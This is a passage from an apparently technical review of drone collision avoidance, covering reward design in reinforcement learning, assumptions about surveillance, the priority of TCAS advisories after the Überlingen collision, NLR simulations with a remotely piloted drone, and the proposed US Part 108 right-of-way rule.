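A pilot test without a traffic penalty showed the same problem more clearly. The drone had to reach a layer quickly but enter it at less than 2 m/s. It received a reward of 1 for a correct entry and a penalty of 0.05 for every other step. The trained drone flew slowly all the way, often taking at least 20 more steps than necessary, and the penalties for those extra steps cancelled out the reward. Groot then tried two reward functions that guided the drone along the way. Both produced better policies, even when Groot scored them with the original reward.

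Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) later studied when a learned policy acts and when it stays idle, in *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*. This choice matters in dense traffic because an unnecessary manoeuvre can create a new conflict.

### What the planners can observe

Most of these simulations give the planner exact positions and speeds. Li and colleagues add noise to the drones' motion but not to the measurements, and each drone receives the exact position of every intruder within 1,000 m. Bertram and colleagues also assume perfect surveillance, and FastMDP lacks only the other aircraft's intent.

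Groot's drones also have exact data, but on only five other aircraft at a time, which makes the problem partially observable. A drone can resolve a conflict, drop the other aircraft from its list and turn straight back towards it. Groot suggests giving the drones past observations or keeping recent conflicts on the list.

Ong and Kochenderfer's method and the speed advisory method both use QMDP, so they account for uncertainty about aircraft positions but not for the value of reducing it. Results that assume perfect surveillance are probably optimistic, especially for small drones that have to detect each other with a camera or radar.

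### When an advisory contradicts a controller

When a controller and a collision avoidance system give a crew opposite instructions, the system's resolution advisory (RA) takes priority because the system has coordinated it with the other aircraft. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, each at 1,500 ft/min, they gain 1,000 ft of vertical separation in 20 seconds. If the crew with the climb RA instead follows a controller's instruction to descend, both aircraft descend at the same rate and gain no vertical separation.

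On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after their crews followed conflicting instructions. The aircraft were converging at the same altitude when a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now state explicitly that a TCAS resolution advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction. The costs used in ACAS X depend on this rule because they are calculated on the assumption that pilots usually follow the system's advice.

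### Controllers and drones that act on their own

A drone that loses its control link can still follow a resolution advisory (RA) automatically. Bleakley and Sunil, in *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, report simulations of this at NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. Experienced controllers handled a large drone equipped with TCAS among normal traffic around Rotterdam, and a military drone pilot flew it remotely.

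In one scenario, the drone lost its link while climbing after take-off. It changed its transponder code to signal the failure and flew a planned route at its last cleared altitude, 3,000 ft. About 20 seconds later, the remote pilot telephoned the controller. A departing Boeing 737 then came into conflict with the drone, and the 737's pilot ignored the RA, as the researchers had instructed. The drone descended automatically, resolved the conflict and climbed back to 3,000 ft.

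The participants preferred this automatic return to staying at the new altitude. A drone that stayed there could leave controlled airspace or occupy a non-standard level, which would force the controller to clear several levels around it. Returning might restart the original conflict, but the participants expected TCAS and the controller to deal with that. In a decision model, their preference corresponds to a high penalty on unpredictable behaviour, which a penalty on the manoeuvre alone would not capture.

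The controller could follow events because the radar display showed the RA, a feature Dutch controllers do not currently have. The remote pilot did not know about the conflict and would have liked the controller to mention it on the telephone.

In a second scenario, the remote pilot added to the confusion after an airliner mistakenly began descending towards the drone. The first alert came 18 seconds before closest approach, and the remote pilot turned left without waiting for clearance. A few seconds later, TCAS issued an instruction to monitor vertical speed, but the remote pilot missed it and kept turning. The airliner climbed in response to its own resolution advisory, and this resolved the conflict. The controller had expected a vertical manoeuvre, but the turn left the drone 3 miles off course, where it could have met other traffic.

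The turn was still a sensible precaution, because it would have increased the horizontal distance at closest approach from 0.3 to 0.7 nautical miles if the airliner had not climbed. Bleakley and Sunil nevertheless recommend that remote pilots stop any earlier manoeuvre and follow the resolution advisory (RA) as soon as it appears.

In an earlier round of simulations, pilots and controllers duplicated effort at the separation stage. The drone's display often alerted its pilot at about the same time as the controller noticed the conflict, and the pilot's radio reports added to the controller's work. Bleakley and Sunil advise remote pilots flying in controlled airspace to wait briefly before reporting such an alert and to get clearance before manoeuvring.

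These simulations are useful for finding faults in procedures but not for estimating how often those faults occur. They involved only a few participants, and the researchers scripted errors and switched off the controllers' usual conflict warnings to create the encounters. In most scenarios, the remote pilot knew about the planned conflicts in advance. General Atomics, which makes the drone, paid for the research.

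### The proposed US rule for drones beyond sight

In the United States, operators need case-by-case permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version entered White House review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December. The law requires the FAA to issue the final rule by 7 December.

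The most disputed provision would give drones the right of way over some crewed aircraft. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists four situations in which the drone would still have to yield:

- the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position, through a system called ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
- the encounter is in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Class B or C)
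- the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- the drone is over one of the most densely populated areas

A drone can yield only to aircraft it can detect. A receiver is enough to detect those that broadcast their positions. In the other three situations, the crewed aircraft may not be broadcasting, so the drone would need radar, a camera or information from the ground.

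The proposal is convenient for drone designers because it shifts responsibility to the aircraft that are hardest for a drone to detect. But the pilots of those aircraft may be unable to see a small drone in time to yield. Many commenters also argued that rules that vary by location would confuse pilots. More than half of the original comments concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, and the FAA took further comments on it until 11 February 2026. The US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

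Crowell & Moring describes the proposed requirements as performance-based, meaning they specify what a system must achieve and leave the method to the designer. The designer would still choose the penalties for colliding and for leaving the route, and how they apply over time. Right of way would instead affect the model's prediction of what the other pilot will do.

Suppose a light aircraft without a transmitter has a 2% chance of hitting the drone if neither reacts, and the drone can always escape by manoeuvring. At a penalty ratio of 100, the drone manoeuvres when the risk is above 1%. If the designer assumes 90% of pilots will see the drone and yield, the modelled risk falls to 0.2%, so the drone keeps its path. If only 10% of pilots actually yield, the true risk is 1.8%. The designer would need a ratio above 500 to make the drone manoeuvre despite the mistaken assumption, but the drone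 would then leave its path in many harmless encounters too. Measurements of how often pilots see and avoid small drones would be a better basis for the model than the assumption that pilots obey the rule.
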